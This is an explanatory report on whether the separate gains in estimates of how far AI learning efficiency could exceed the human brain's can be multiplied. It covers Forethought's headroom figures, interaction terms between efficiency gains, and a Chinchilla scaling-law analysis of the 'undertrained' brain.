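# Do the gains multiply? Overlap and uncertainty in estimates of how efficiently AI could learn

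## What gains are multiplied to estimate how far AI learning could improve?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software, and the improved software then does the research faster. The stock of computer chips stays fixed, so all the progress comes from using the same chips better. Forecasting the size of such an explosion requires estimating how much software could improve before reaching its limits. One way is to take the human brain as a benchmark, list the advantages an artificial learner could have over it, estimate the size of each advantage, and multiply the estimates. Multiplying is right only if the advantages are separate, and there are reasons to doubt that they are.

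### Training, computation and efficiency

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network makes a prediction about a piece of data, such as the next word in a passage, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make that prediction slightly better. This process repeats over a huge body of text, which researchers measure in tokens (words or parts of words).

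Each prediction and each adjustment to the parameters takes arithmetic, which is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the training computation is the total number of FLOPs in a training run. This total grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade off the size of the network against the amount of data.

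An efficiency gain is any change of method that gets more out of the same computation. Suppose a new algorithm needs 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to reach a level of performance that used to take 1e25. The gain is tenfold. The developer can build the same system with a tenth of the computation, or keep using 1e25 FLOP and get a system that would have needed 1e26 under the old method. Forecasters call the 1e26 figure effective compute, which is the computation actually used multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

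Because the numbers get large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is about a factor of three. Multiplying gains means adding their OOMs, so a tenfold gain (1 OOM) and a hundredfold gain (2 OOMs) make a thousandfold gain (3 OOMs). This shorthand makes errors look small, since an estimate that is "4 OOMs too high" is too high by a factor of 10,000.

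### Why forecasters want to know the headroom

The fullest version of the estimate is in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper by Davidson and Houlden published in August 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Their scenario starts when an AI company deploys AI that can fully automate AI research and development, which they call ASARA. They suppose that this lets the company replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

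From that moment, software improves until it reaches its effective limits, the point where no software could get more capability from the same amount of computation. Such a point must exist, because no program could get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. The headroom is the distance between the first ASARA's software and those limits.

Headroom caps total progress. It also affects the speed of progress, because in Davidson and Houlden's simulation the returns to research decline as software nears its limits and reach zero when it gets there. With more headroom, progress can accelerate for longer. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, from extra chips and better software together, so Davidson and Houlden treat each OOM of headroom as one year of AI progress at the recent pace. On their assumptions, there is a roughly 60% chance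 that the explosion produces more than three years of progress in less than one year. There is a roughly 20% chance that it produces more than ten years of progress in that time, which would be impossible with only 8 OOMs of headroom.

### From the first automated researchers to the human brain

The first of the estimate's two steps compares ASARA's learning efficiency with a human's. Davidson and Houlden suppose that a brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP a second and that learning lasts 30 years, or about 1e9 seconds, so human lifetime learning takes 1e24 FLOP. For ASARA they assume a training run of 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what the research group Epoch AI thought the biggest AI laboratory could manage by the end of the decade. ASARA therefore uses 10,000 times as much compute as a human, which makes its learning 4 OOMs less efficient.

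The ratio means little unless the two learners end up about equally good. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that a trained ASARA does as much useful research per unit of computation as a human expert's brain. To check that this fits their definition, they consider a laboratory that runs ASARA on 1e21 FLOP per second, which is the computing power of a million brains. If the laboratory employs 1,000 researchers, that is 1,000 brains per researcher, close to the 900 that come from 30 copies at 30 times human speed.

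The paper calls this "a very toy calculation". Nobody knows how much compute it will take to train ASARA, and the figure for the brain is an estimate, so the paper widens its estimate of the gap to 2–6 OOMs.

The gap concerns computation, which is easy to confuse with data. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, estimates that this is 3–4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving models, even after counting the teenager's previous 16 years as training. That figure is similar to the one for ASARA, but it measures data rather than computation. A brain does an enormous amount of processing on each thing it sees, so it can learn from very little data and still use a lot of computation. The largest factor in the second step of the estimate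 depends on that possibility.

### From the human brain to effective limits

Evolution need not have produced the best possible learner, and schooling is hardly the best possible training set. In the second step, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways a learner could do better than a person. The first three concern the data, and the other four concern the brain's algorithm. The last column of the table converts their ranges into OOMs, rounded to the nearest half (own arithmetic).

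| Advantage over the brain | Reason given | Range | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough data | A brain has perhaps 1e14 synapses, the counterpart of parameters, but takes in only about 1e9 data points in 30 years, at one a second | 10–100,000x | 1–5 |
| Relevant data | An expert in machine learning spends at most 8 hours a day on focused learning that bears on AI research, and plausibly much less | 3–10x | 0.5–1 |
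| Better data | Even relevant material is far from optimal; AI could curate it and add demonstrations of superhuman performance | 3–300x | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from physical constraints | Signals cross the brain slowly, the brain cannot reuse one set of weights in several places, and each synapse changes only in response to its surroundings | 3–100x | 0.5–2 |
| Variation between humans | People differ widely in ability, so combining the best mutations and making more changes of the same kind might add over 100 IQ points | 3–10x | 0.5–1 |
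| Better learning algorithms | Evolution searches blindly, and the brain's algorithm has to fit in a genome of about 1e9 bits | 3–30x | 0.5–1.5 |
| Coordination | People work together through language, which is slow and imperfect; copies of an AI could share their internal activations directly | 3–10x | 0.5–1 |
| **All seven multiplied** | | **about 7,000x to 90 trillion x** | **4–14** |

Some of these ranges come from calculations. For the first, Davidson and Houlden apply to the brain a rule that developers use to match the size of a language model to its data. By that rule, the brain is severely undertrained, meaning it has seen far too little data for its size. They concede that the best balance for a brain could be completely different, but still think undertraining is very plausible because animals do not live long enough to learn for thousands of years. The low end of the second range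 is a factor of three because an AI can study for 24 hours a day and a person for 8. The range for human variation comes from a rough conversion in which doubling the computation of a lifetime's learning corresponds to about 30 IQ points. A difference of 100 points therefore takes a little over three doublings, or about 10x the computation.

The other four are much closer to guesses. Davidson and Houlden also give reasons for a smaller number for physical constraints. The chips that first run advanced AI will have their own constraints, such as how fast they can reach memory. Evolution could also design the brain's hardware and software together, which a software explosion on fixed chips could not do. They illustrate evolution's blindness with a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. This example doesn't show whether the waste in the brain's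 learning algorithm is threefold or thirtyfold, and Davidson and Houlden say the size is hard to know.

Davidson explained where the numbers came from in the comments on the LessWrong forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. He interviewed people about ways to improve on the brain, asked how large they guessed each gain to be, and had others review the answers. One reader asked why he put the gain from better learning algorithms at 3–30x when known physical limits would hardly rule out 300x or 3 million. Davidson replied that this factor in effect covered all the improvements nobody had listed, that it was "especially ungrounded", and that it would be fair to use a much wider range for the limits as a whole. But he maintained that the list contained some evidence, because readers can see roughly how he reached the numbers for undertraining, relevance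 and human variation, and because the interviews turned up several large gains when they might have turned up none.

That is a reasonable defence of listing the factors, but a weaker defence of their total. At the top of the range, the three data factors supply 8.5 of the 14 orders of magnitude, and undertraining alone supplies 5 (own arithmetic). Undertraining is both the best-documented factor and the largest, but its estimate depends on applying a rule for language models to the brain, which works differently.

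### The totals

Multiplying the seven low ends gives 10 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 7,290, or just under 4 OOMs. Multiplying the high ends gives about 9e13, or just under 14 OOMs (own arithmetic). Davidson and Houlden report the same 4 and 14, but they lowered the 14 to 10 because it seemed extremely high to them and they saw "some risk of double counting" between the factors. Adding the two steps then gives 2 + 4 = 6 OOMs at the bottom and 6 + 10 = 16 at the top. Without the reduction, the top would have been 20. Their simulation treats every value between 6 and 16 as equally likely, with a midpoint of 11.

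Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that even the reduced figure is large by historical standards. Epoch AI found that training efficiency for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, improved by 2 OOMs in three years, and found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. A reader of the LessWrong version pointed out that Epoch AI measured how far the computation needed for a fixed level of performance fell, whereas Davidson and Houlden's 4–10 OOMs refer to extra capability from a fixed amount of computation. Gains of the first kind must run out sooner, since nobody could train a human-level system with the computation that GPT-4 uses for a single prediction. Davidson agreed that this weakened the historical argument against a high ceiling.

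The same reader cited the fall in the cost of transistors, about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, as a precedent for very large gains. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, so they are a poor guide to how far one can get beyond the brain. He suggested energy use as a closer comparison. On his rough figures, ordinary (irreversible) computing could become about 6 OOMs more energy-efficient than the brain before it reached a physical limit. That figure falls inside the 4–10 range, but it measures energy efficiency and doesn't show how far learning efficiency could improve.

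### Forethought's figures from March 2025

Five months earlier, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) had used the same method from a different starting point. The short research note starts from a then-hypothetical GPT-6 and assumes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That implies a training run of 1e29 FLOP, 5 OOMs more than human lifetime learning. For gains beyond the brain's efficiency, the note briefly lists much the same advantages: undertraining, the small share of life that people spend on focused study, poor data, biological constraints, coordination through language, differences between people and evolution's lack of foresight. It gives no separate range for any of them. Instead, it adds the 4–10 OOMs estimated in Davidson and Houlden's paper, which it cited before that paper's publication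 in August. The total is 9–15 OOMs with a midpoint of 12, of which about 5 would match the brain's efficiency and 7 would go beyond it. The note counts only training efficiency and predicts that other software gains would raise the figure somewhat.

A companion paper from the same day, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), gives two slightly different totals. The body lists 5 OOMs up to the brain and 7 beyond it, for a total of 12. The summary gives about 13, which it equates with roughly four jumps in capability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The paper doesn't explain the extra OOM, a factor of ten, though counting 8 beyond the brain instead of 7 would produce it.

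The midpoints of 11, 12 and 13 are close, but they are not independent, because all three documents draw on the same set of advantages over the brain. A mistake in that set would affect all three.

### Two separate worries

The risk that Davidson and Houlden mention is real. For example, a learner that studies only what is relevant to its work has already discarded much useless material, which is part of what improving data quality would do. Similarly, the table lists the rule that a synapse changes only in response to its surroundings as a physical constraint, but the rule is also a feature of the brain's learning algorithm, so someone estimating the gain from a better algorithm may well count it again. In such cases the second gain is worth less once the first is in place, and the product overstates the total. Lowering the top of the range from 14 to 10 makes some allowance for this, but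 it does not identify which factors overlap or by how much. It also leaves the bottom at 4, although the low ends would overlap too.

The range of 4–14 OOMs may also be too wide, even if the seven advantages don't overlap. A total of 4 requires every factor to be at the bottom of its range, and 14 requires every factor to be at the top. If the errors in the seven guesses are independent, either extreme is far less likely than a mixture of high and low values, so the likely totals would fall in a narrower range. Correcting for overlap would lower the whole estimate, while this correction would raise the bottom and lower the top.

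## When is it correct to multiply separate efficiency gains?

Suppose one change to a training method makes learning ten times more efficient and another makes it three times more efficient. Whether the two together make it thirty times more efficient depends on how the gains were measured. If the threefold gain was measured on a system that already had the tenfold improvement, multiplying them is correct. If both gains were measured against the original system, the product can be too high or too low.

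### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of scale

The usual measure of such improvements is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare improvements that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. (Tom Davidson, the lead author, later co-wrote Forethought's estimate of headroom.) The gain is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train a model with the improvement and C′ is the computation the unimproved method would need to perform equally well.

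This gives one number for one size of training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the number with a function of the amount of computation, C. A method here means everything about training except the amount of computation: the network's design, the rule that adjusts its parameters, and the balance between parameters and data. If A is the old method and A′ is the new one, the compute-equivalent gain function, f, is defined so that A′ with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as A with C FLOP. A single multiplier, such as "10x", is the value of f at one particular C.

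If f is constant, one test at any scale is enough to measure it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) contrasts this case with a hypothetical improvement that gives 2x at 1e15 FLOP and 1,000x at 1e25. A laboratory that tested it only at the smaller scale would miss the 1,000x gain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a handful of scale-dependent changes may account for much of the efficiency gain that researchers have measured so far.

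The function can also have gaps. If a method stops improving at some level of performance, no finite amount of computation will take it further, so there is no multiplier above that level. Davidson and colleagues give the example of software that lets a language model run code and browse the web. A bare model of any size can't do those tasks, so no amount of extra training would be enough.

When f varies, "a tenfold gain" is ambiguous. Suppose f is 10 at 1e24 FLOP and grows tenfold with every hundredfold increase in computation. A developer who only wants to match what the old method achieved with 1e24 FLOP now needs 1e23, a tenfold reduction. But a developer who still uses 1e24 gets a system that the old method would need 1e26 to match, a hundredfold gain (own arithmetic). Davidson and colleagues accept both definitions but warn against mixing them.

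Forethought's range of 4–10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain assumes a fixed amount of computation. At the top of that range, a better learner using 1e24 FLOP would match a brain-like learner using 1e34 FLOP (this report's calculation). Nobody has observed what a brain-like learner could do with 1e34 FLOP.

### Why gains measured in sequence multiply

Suppose the old method needs 1e25 FLOP to reach some level of performance. Improvement A cuts this to 1e24, and adding improvement B cuts it to 2.5e23. A's gain is 1e25/1e24 = 10, and B's gain with A in place is 1e24/2.5e23 = 4. The product, 40, equals the total gain, 1e25/2.5e23, because the 1e24 cancels out. Multiplying is correct here however much A and B overlap, since any overlap has already reduced B's measured gain.

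If f(C) is A's gain at compute C, the combined gain at C is f(C) multiplied by B's gain at C/f(C) (own derivation). B's gain therefore has to be taken at the compute left after A's reduction, which is 1e24 FLOP in the example, not at the original 1e25.

Davidson and colleagues multiplied two such gains for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Training on human demonstrations improved human judges' ratings of its answers by more than a 30-fold increase in scale would have. Training the resulting model on human preferences then improved the ratings by more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Multiplying the two gave a combined gain of more than 3,900-fold.

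The gains were measured in the right order, the second with the first in place, but the model sizes in the two comparisons don't connect. The 130 is the ratio between the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, and one with 1.3 billion. Linking the comparisons would require either an ordinary GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters or an InstructGPT with about 45 million (own arithmetic), and the comparison included neither. Multiplying the gains to get 3,900 therefore means assuming that at least one of them stays the same size outside the range tested.

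### What the separate numbers must have in common

The middle figure cancels only if it is the same quantity in both gains, which requires them to use the same unit, start from the right reference system and apply at the right scale.

Units are the easiest to get wrong, because people use "efficiency" for savings in both arithmetic and time. FlashAttention, for example, runs one of the main steps in a language model with fewer transfers to and from the chip's slow memory, but the amount of arithmetic stays the same. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives it a compute-equivalent gain of 1x, although it makes training 2–4 times faster. A forecaster can include the speedup in a total of time saved, but not in a list of FLOP multipliers. Other improvements may save few FLOP. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) argues that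 compute efficiency was not necessarily the main contribution of changes to model design between 2019 and 2024.

The size of an efficiency gain also depends on the performance measure. Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics and science, was improved by further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers and by a voting procedure that submits the most common of many answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from the papers alone at 67x on a set of university course problems and 5x on a multiple-choice science test. With voting added, the estimates rose to 2,400x and 12x, so voting contributed a further factor of about 36 on the course problems and 2.4 on the multiple-choice test (own arithmetic). Davidson and colleagues found some of the estimates in this set implausibly high, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. But even a rough difference between the tests is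 enough to rule out multiplying a factor from one test by a factor from another.

Depending on the reference system, multiplying gains can count the same improvement twice. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. A later variant of the Transformer, the mixture of experts, uses only some parts of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the variant's gain over an ordinary Transformer is a constant 2x. Its gain over an LSTM is much larger and grows with scale, because it includes the Transformer's own gain. It is therefore correct to multiply the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by the variant's 2x over the Transformer, but multiplying two gains that are both measured against the LSTM would count the Transformer's gain twice. A gain may also fail to carry over from one system to another. Adam, a popular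 rule for adjusting parameters, reduces the compute needed to train Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other rules.

Scale can even turn a gain into a loss. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) compared training on raw web data with training on a filtered set that kept about 10% of it. The filtered set was better when computation was limited, but its advantage shrank as computation grew and finally reversed. By then, the model was training on each example in the filtered set dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models, with unfiltered data working best given enough computation. A filtering gain measured in a small run therefore shouldn't be multiplied by gains measured in a large one.

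### The interaction term

Even if the units, reference and scale all match, one condition remains: each gain must be measured with the earlier ones in place. Often researchers have instead compared each improvement separately with a common baseline. The product is then only a guess at the combined gain, and the interaction term measures how wrong the guess is:

interaction = log(combined gain) − log(gain of A alone) − log(gain of B alone)

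With base-10 logarithms, the interaction is measured in OOMs. If it is zero, multiplying the gains is correct. If it is negative, the combined gain is smaller than the product (sub-multiplicative), and if it is positive, the combined gain is larger (super-multiplicative). For example, Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the conventional assumption with gains of 2x and 3x that combine to 6x. If these gains combined to only 4x, the interaction would be log(4/6), or about −0.18 OOMs (own arithmetic). For more than two gains, the interaction is the log of the combined gain minus the sum of the logs of the separate gains.

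The interaction term is also the change in B's gain, in OOMs, when A is already in place, because the combined gain equals A's gain alone times B's gain with A in place. The same is true with A and B swapped.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues expected this term to be negative for the improvements they studied. They suspected that applying several improvements to the same task brings diminishing returns, making the combined gain "much lower than the product of individual CEGs" (compute-equivalent gains). One of their reasons was that multiplying the gains quickly produces enormous totals. They could not test their suspicion because few studies reported both the separate gains and the combined one.

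### Two toy cases with opposite errors

Suppose a company spends 1e25 FLOP training on web text, 90% of which is useless copied advertising. One tool deletes copied pages and another deletes advertising. Either tool alone removes that 90% and reduces training compute to 1e24 FLOP, a 10x gain. Using both still takes 1e24 FLOP, because the first tool has already removed everything the second would delete. Multiplying the two gains gives 100x, but the true combined gain is 10x, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 OOM (own arithmetic).

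The product, 100x, would be right only if 99% of the original text were useless and the later tool deleted 90% of what the earlier one had left. Multiplying the gains therefore assumes far more waste than either tool has been shown to remove. If the tools partly overlap, the combined gain is between 10x and 100x. For example, it would be 20x if the later tool deleted half of what was left.

Now suppose a training run uses 100 units of computation, 50 to generate practice solutions and 50 to learn from them. Cutting the computation for generation tenfold reduces the total to 5 + 50 = 55 units, a gain of 1.8x. Cutting the computation for learning tenfold instead gives the same gain. The product of the two gains is 3.3x, but making both cuts reduces the total to 5 + 5 = 10 units, a gain of 10x, so the interaction is about +0.48 OOMs (own arithmetic).

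Here the product is too low because each unimproved stage limits the gain from improving the other. While learning still uses 50 units, even eliminating generation would only halve the total. Once generation uses only 5 units, learning makes up 50 of the remaining 55, so a tenfold reduction in learning gives a 5.5x gain.

Multiplying overstates the total when two improvements remove the same waste, and understates it when each one relieves a bottleneck that was limiting the other. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of their range because of double counting, but bottlenecks among AI's advantages over the brain would be a reason to raise it.

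### How much credit each component gets

Researchers often measure a component's contribution by adding only that component to an old system, or by removing only that component from a finished one. The two methods can give very different answers. The table applies both to the toy cases, along with a third method that averages a component's contribution over every possible order of adding the components (own arithmetic).

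| Credit in OOMs | Add one to the old system | Remove one from the finished system | Average over all orders | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tools that delete the same text | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 |
| Two stages, each ten times cheaper | 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.52 | 0.74 + 0.74 = 1.48 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 |

Removing either deletion tool changes nothing because the other can do the whole job, so each gets zero credit. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same point about two parts of a language model with identical roles. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an investment example in which neither of two features gets credit for any of the return when credit is measured by removing each one.

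With two components, the credits from addition and removal miss the true total by the same amount, the interaction term, in opposite directions. This affects how to read experiments such as one in which Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gains from individual components by removing them one at a time from a modern Transformer. The product of those gains was larger than the combined gain. In their analogy, a modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run far worse than the Model T did, because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts. Blaming the whole loss on the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved, and the same would happen with every other part.

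In the table, measuring gains by removing components exaggerates the total for the two stages, which depend on each other, but not for the two tools, which duplicate each other. So if the Model T explanation is right, the experiment is evidence that the components depend on each other rather than that their gains were double counted. Multiplying the gains from adding the same components one at a time to an old system could underestimate the total.

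Adding components one at a time always gives the correct total, but the gain credited to each component depends on the order. Whichever deletion tool is added first is credited with the full 1 OOM, and the other with nothing. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs, is a real example. Its developers made six changes in turn, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. The third change appeared to subtract 0.9 percentage points and the fourth to add 3.8 (own arithmetic), but each figure describes the effect of a change only when it is added to the changes before it. A different order might have given different figures with the same final result.

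*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) discusses the same problem in forecasting, where analysts replace one input at a time to explain why two forecasts differ. Its remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each component its average contribution over all possible orders. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used the rule to divide credit for improvements in language models, attributing 60–95% to larger training runs and 5–40% to better algorithms.

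For the seven advantages over the brain, the rule would require averaging over 5,040 orders (own arithmetic) and knowing the combined gain from every subset of the seven. That includes the gain from the full set, which is the number the forecasters are trying to find. But they don't need to divide the credit fairly. Any order gives the same total, so they can choose a convenient one and estimate each advantage assuming the learner already has the earlier ones. Davidson and Houlden come close to this in their treatment of better data, which they describe as an improvement on material that is already relevant. They set no such condition for most of the other factors.

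## Do a better-sized model, longer training and better data count as separate gains?

Two of the seven advantages over the brain, enough data and better data, involve a trade-off that researchers have measured closely in language models and summarized in a formula. The formula gives a model's error from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Davidson and Houlden applied it to the brain to get the largest factor in their list. The same formula lets us calculate how far that factor overlaps with better data.

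### The Chinchilla scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between the size of a network and the amount of text it reads. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the final error of these models to the formula

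error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The error is the model's average surprise at the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. E, at 1.69, is the part that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra error of a network with only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from stopping after a limited amount of data. The published constants are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The sum of the size term and the data term is the reducible error, the part that more computation can lower.

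Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so C = 6ND. Suppose a developer with a fixed C makes the network 1% larger. It can then read about 1% fewer tokens. The size term falls by α% of its value, and the data term rises by β% of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

With the published exponents, the size term then makes up 45% of the reducible error and the data term 55%. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives the best split for any budget:

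N = 1.34 × (C/6)^0.45 and D = (C/6)^0.55 / 1.34

If a developer always uses the best split, the reducible error is proportional to C^-0.154. Ten times the computation lowers it by about 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the computation (own arithmetic). A modest difference in error therefore corresponds to a very large difference in computation.

The result changed how developers trained their models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published a scaling law recommending that developers with ten times more computation make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. By that standard, the large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

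Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training error with a fixed amount of training computation. Developers often train small models on many more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards.

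### What later fits changed

The rule of thumb has held up better than the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered most of the original data from the colours of the points in a published chart, fitted the formula again, and found that the published constants fitted these points badly. Much of the problem came from rounding the exponents, which were 0.3392 and 0.2849 before rounding. The rest came from a fitting program that had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The new fit (A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366) implies about 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla itself, whereas the original constants imply about 70. Even so, for runs of 1e26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40.

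Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, explained why Kaplan's law differed so much from Chinchilla's. Using over 900 training runs, they first reproduced Kaplan's result that the best model size grows roughly as C^0.86, where C is training compute. They then included the compute used by the network's last layer, which Kaplan had left out, shortened the warm-up period for small models, and tuned the training settings to each model's size. With all three corrections, the exponent was 0.50–0.52 and the best ratio was 11–22 tokens per parameter, in close agreement with Chinchilla.

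Further checks have found similar ratios. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original paper's description allowed three ways of counting a model's parameters, which differed by up to 15%. The best ratio stayed at about 20 under all three. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted the same runs with fixed exponents and got about 36.

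The shape of the formula is a more serious problem for the brain calculation. The formula adds the size term to the data term, so it treats the benefit of a larger network as independent of how much data the network sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skaling*, using their own training runs and the 404 runs behind Farseer, an alternative law from *Predictable Scale* (2025). They found that increasing size and data together lowered the error by more than the additive formula allows. The formula was accurate for balanced models but wrong by several percent for the most unbalanced ones.

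Their remedy is to raise the sum of the two terms to a power, k:

error = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this formula is the Chinchilla law. The best fits had k between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two main sets, and 0.77 on the original Chinchilla data. The equation for the best split stays the same, because whatever minimises the sum also minimises any positive power of it, but the fitted constants are different. When Videau and colleagues predicted their largest runs from smaller ones, their predictions were off by an average of 0.7% with the new formula and 5.2% with the old one.

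These fits also depend on the analyst's choices. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, showed that differences in training setup and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the fitted constants nearly always depended on which range of runs the analysis included. A calculation for the brain therefore needs to be repeated with several sets of constants.

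### The undertrained brain

For the brain, Forethought's counts of 1e14 synapses and 1e9 data points take the place of N and D. With the published constants, the two terms are:

- size term: 406.4/(1e14)^0.34 = 0.007
- data term: 410.7/(1e9)^0.28 = 1.24

The reducible error is about 1.25, and more than 99% of it comes from the shortage of data. The compute is 6 × 1e14 × 1e9 = 6e23 FLOP, which is close to the 1e24 that Forethought assumes for human lifetime learning and, by coincidence, almost exactly what Chinchilla used. But Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while a brain gets one data point per 100,000 synapses (own arithmetic).

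The least computation that could reach the same error of 1.25 is 1.3e19 FLOP. At this optimum, the error splits into a size term of 0.56 and a data term of 0.68, which correspond to a network with about 255 million parameters trained on 8.4e9 data points. Compared with the brain, this network has about 390,000 times fewer parameters but trains on about 8 times as much data, so it uses about 47,000 times less computation, a difference of 4.7 OOMs (own arithmetic).

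Forethought reports a gain of 4–5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and cites code by Tamay Besiroglu that gives 4.5. Rounding may explain the difference, because the unrounded exponents also give 4.5. The table repeats the calculation for several fits (this report's own arithmetic).

| Constants | α | β | Excess computation of the brain, in OOMs | Parameters of an equally good model at the best split |
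|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 4.7 | 255 million |
| The same, before rounding | 0.339 | 0.285 | 4.5 | 350 million |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 4.7 | 290 million |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 5.5 | 46 million |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 5.5 | 110 million |

The refits hardly change the answer, and the formula that handles unbalanced models better makes the brain look even more undertrained. If the brain obeys a law of this kind and the counts of synapses and data points are right, the gain is about 4.5–5.5 OOMs. That is at or just above the top of Forethought's range of 1–5 OOMs for this factor. The lower part of that range must reflect doubts about those premises.

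These figures are reductions in computation at the same level of error, whereas Forethought's total measures extra capability from the same computation. At 6e23 FLOP, the best split reduces the reducible error to 0.24. A learner that kept the brain's ratio of synapses to data would need about 7.9e28 FLOP to match that, so the gain by Forethought's definition is 5.1 OOMs instead of 4.7 (own arithmetic).

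### One reallocation, listed twice

Given the same 6e23 FLOP as the brain, the best learner has about 3e10 parameters and trains on about 3e12 data points. It is 3,000 times smaller than the brain and uses 3,000 times more data. A forecaster could easily list these as two advantages, that artificial learners can be the right size and that they can train for longer than a human life.

To see what happens if someone multiplies the gains, we can score each learner by its excess computation, which is the computation it used divided by the least that would have reached the same error on the same kind of data. The table shows the effect of each change alone and then of both together (own arithmetic).

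| Learner | Parameters | Data points | Reducible error | Excess computation, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1e14 | 1e9 | 1.25 | 4.7 |
| Smaller, same data | 3e10 | 1e9 | 1.35 | 1.4 |
| Same size, more data | 1e14 | 3e12 | 0.14 | 1.9 |
| Smaller, more data | 3e10 | 3e12 | 0.24 | 0 |

Shrinking the network gains 3.3 OOMs on its own, and extending its training gains 2.7. Multiplying them gives 6.0 OOMs, but making both changes gains only 4.7, so the product is about 20 times too high. The gains overlap because both changes address the same problem, too many parameters per data point. Once the network is 3,000 times smaller, much of that problem is gone, so longer training adds less.

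Forethought avoids this mistake because its list has a single entry for undertraining. Gundlach and colleagues likewise calculate one multiplier for the whole change from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's. A forecaster could make the mistake by adding "longer training" or "a better-sized model" to a list that already includes undertraining.

Doubling the brain's synapses would double the computation but lower the reducible error by only about 0.0015, or 0.1%. Even infinitely many synapses would remove only the size term of 0.007. For the well-balanced learner in the last row of the table, doubling the number of parameters lowers the reducible error by over 9% (own arithmetic). A forecaster who measured the benefit of a larger network on an undertrained learner like the brain would therefore get a figure far too low for a learner with plenty of data.

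### Better data for an undertrained learner

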